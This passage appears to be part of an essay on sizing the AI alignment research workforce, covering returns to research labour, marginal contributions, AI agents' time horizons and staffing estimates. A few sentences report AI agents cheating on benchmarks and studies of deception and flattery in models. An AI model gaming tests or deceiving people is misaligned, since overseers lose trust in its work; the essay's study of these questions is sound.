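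In a common economic model of innovation, the speed of progress is proportional to E^λ, where E is the amount of research labour and λ (lambda) measures how well contributions stack. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the labour to double the speed, and if λ is 0, extra labour does nothing, as in Soares's model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averaged published estimates for three subfields of AI research and got a λ of 1.40. Doubling the labour would then make progress 2.6 times as fast.

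That figure is probably a poor guide to alignment. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers, so the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from greater computing power. The estimates also use the number of published authors as a proxy for labour. And they measure how efficiently developers can train AI models, whereas much of alignment research has no comparable score to improve.

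### Large numbers or a few well-supported people

The lack of a score was also central to an online dispute about how large the field should be. One writer, who put the number of full-time technical researchers at around 150, thought the problem probably needed tens of thousands of people for several decades. A critic replied that a company with a hard technical problem assigns its best people and supports them well, rather than sending 10,000 people to work on it. The critic had heard leading alignment researchers complain that newcomers with little background were making it harder to think, and expected a much larger field to become more conformist.

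The writer answered that the 10,000 could work in hundreds of separate organisations, and that it would be very surprising if 150 were the ideal number. The critic agreed that many new groups had appeared, but thought nearly all of them were pursuing research agendas at least five years old. The writer suggested that newcomers might be learning to defer to authority because everyone told them they needed intensive mentoring.

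The critic's best argument was that alignment has no measure of success as simple as the one start-ups have. Thousands of start-ups can try different things because, in the long run, money roughly shows which ones are succeeding. Without such a measure, a large group working on alignment may end up chasing whatever its members can count, such as papers. This is Kokotajlo's problem of measurement on a larger scale, and it applies much less to work with a clear test, such as improving an unlearning algorithm.

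### What one more person adds

A hypothetical team of one theorist and two equally good engineers shows how to separate a person's marginal contribution from the team's average. A judge scores each possible combination of members on the same points scale as before.

| Who is working | Points in a year |
|---|---|
| One engineer | 1 |
| The theorist | 2 |
| Two engineers | 2 |
| The theorist and one engineer | 12 |
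| The theorist and two engineers | 14 |

The full team averages 14 ÷ 3, or about 4.7 points per person. But if one engineer left, the team would lose 2 points, which is that engineer's marginal contribution. The theorist's is 12, because the two engineers alone produce 2. The three marginal contributions add up to 16, more than the 14 points the team produces.

If a person must add at least 5 points to be worth having, neither engineer seems to qualify, because the team would lose only 2 of its 14 points if either one left. But it would lose 12 if both left, because once one is gone, the other's marginal contribution rises from 2 to 10. A count that looks at each person separately misses this, even if every score is correct.

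Christiano expected researchers in a mature field to make each other's work more valuable, as the theorist and the first engineer do here. But a new researcher can also make the others less productive. Suppose a third engineer joins and needs so much of the theorist's time that the total falls from 14 to 11. The average is still 2.75 points per person, but the newcomer's marginal contribution is −3. This person may be an excellent engineer who would have added 10 points to a team with a theorist and no engineers.

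A donor deciding whether to pay for another salary needs to know how much one more person would add to that particular team. Dividing what the field has achieved by its headcount gives the average contribution, which could be high even if the next person would add nothing.

### AI systems as research labour

A team like this one might now manage without either engineer, because AI agents can do much of their work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On mainly software tasks, the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models could reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

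The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

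Horizons on real research work inside AI companies also seem to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length that a model completes 80% of the time, based on METR's data, with OpenAI's and Google's measurements on their own employees' tasks. The METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real tasks often have vague instructions and no automatic check, so both sets of figures may be right for the tasks they cover. Anthropic had not published comparable data, and some of Naam's critics think the company may be far ahead.

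METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. On this task, switching to the newer model helped almost as much as adding a second person would if two people worked twice as fast as one.

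The effect may already be visible in a whole company's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is helping with the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Readers can't properly check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

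AI agents have done some alignment research too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten known failures, one at a time, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures, and still worked on a separate test and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is close to the work Shah had in mind for a well-mentored student, since people had already named the problems and built the tests.

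Agents may be much less trustworthy where no good test exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced system is aligned, so researchers use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results prove. Agents could produce far more studies than people can check, and the studies could be connected in ways people don't notice. For example, a thousand studies might look like overwhelming evidence even if they all relied on the same flawed honesty test and so shared its errors.

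### Two to two hundred million researchers

If AI systems reached the level of human experts, the computers of a single company could do the work of a huge number of people. Chan and colleagues estimate how many by dividing the text that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the text that one researcher's daily work requires. They measure both in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time:

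10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The figure of 5 × 10⁵ comes from a benchmark on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because the number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower. Even the low end is more than 3,000 times McAleese's count of 604 technical FTE.

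The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. If it needed 100 times as much, the range would fall to between 20,000 and 2 million. The estimate also counts all the computing power OpenAI has for running its models, including what it needs to serve customers.

This is also a headcount, so the same objections apply. Chan and colleagues note that the systems might duplicate each other's work, or that valuable research might be hard to divide. The systems might also lack the computing power for experiments, or have to wait three months or more for a training run to finish. Even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Copies of the same model would probably also share many blind spots.

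The value of this extra labour depends heavily on λ, the exponent that relates labour to research speed. A thousandfold increase in labour would make research 1,000 times as fast if λ is 1, 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and only twice as fast if λ is 0.1.

### Which human skills stay scarce

For now, people seem to matter most at the beginning and the end of a project. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that agents still get their best results when they work with human researchers. When people and agents created benchmarks together, people were especially important for coming up with ideas. The agents were also not good enough at finding where another agent had cheated.

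METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But the models are improving at this too. METR rated newer ones "borderline above the bar" for this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

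Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 20 for choosing the question and checking the results and 80 for writing code and running experiments. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, and choosing and checking take up 71% of that time. Even if agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 20 days. A field that once needed four people to run experiments for every person who could choose questions and check results would then mostly need more people who can choose and check.

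AI tools could raise or lower the number of people who can contribute. Many of the PhD students whom Shah would have funded qualified because they could carry out a mentor's idea. If an agent can do that for a few dollars, the students' marginal contribution falls towards zero, even though their ability hasn't changed. The 1,121 consultants in Schons and colleagues' estimate are especially exposed to this, because the study looked for people who can build and debug models. But a physicist with good ideas who has never learned to program may now be able to test them. In the notation N(b, c), AI tools are part of the conditions c. Better tools increase what a person can produce, but also what others would have produced without that person.

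So any count needs a date. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would become about 100 times as long in two years, which is less time than many people need to retrain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather have its research done entirely by AIs than by the best human team working without AI. Naam's figures are a reason to doubt that this will happen so soon. Someone choosing a three-year course might still prefer one that teaches them to judge research as well as write code.

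### Counting for a particular task

Despite these problems, planners still need rough numbers, because they have to decide how many salaries, desks and mentors to pay for. A count can help them if it specifies the task and the team.

Suppose a funder wants 40 experiments a year, each about as difficult as the unlearning task in the consultancy trial. Each needs two engineers for two months, plus ten days from a senior researcher who chooses the experiment and checks the results:

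- engineers: 40 × 2 × 2 = 160 months of work a year, or about 14 people
- senior researchers: 40 × 10 = 400 days a year, or about two people

Schons and colleagues estimate that consultancies have between 252 and 3,165 suitable engineers. Even the lowest figure is 18 times what the funder needs, so there is no reason to pay for a more precise count. The money would be better spent on persuading a few good firms to take the work and on finding the two senior researchers.

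To run 4,000 experiments a year, the funder would need more than 1,300 engineers, and the uncertainty in the estimate would start to matter a great deal. It would matter less if agents could do three-quarters of the engineering, since about 330 engineers would then be enough. But the funder would still need around 180 senior researchers, unless agents could also choose the experiments and check the results.
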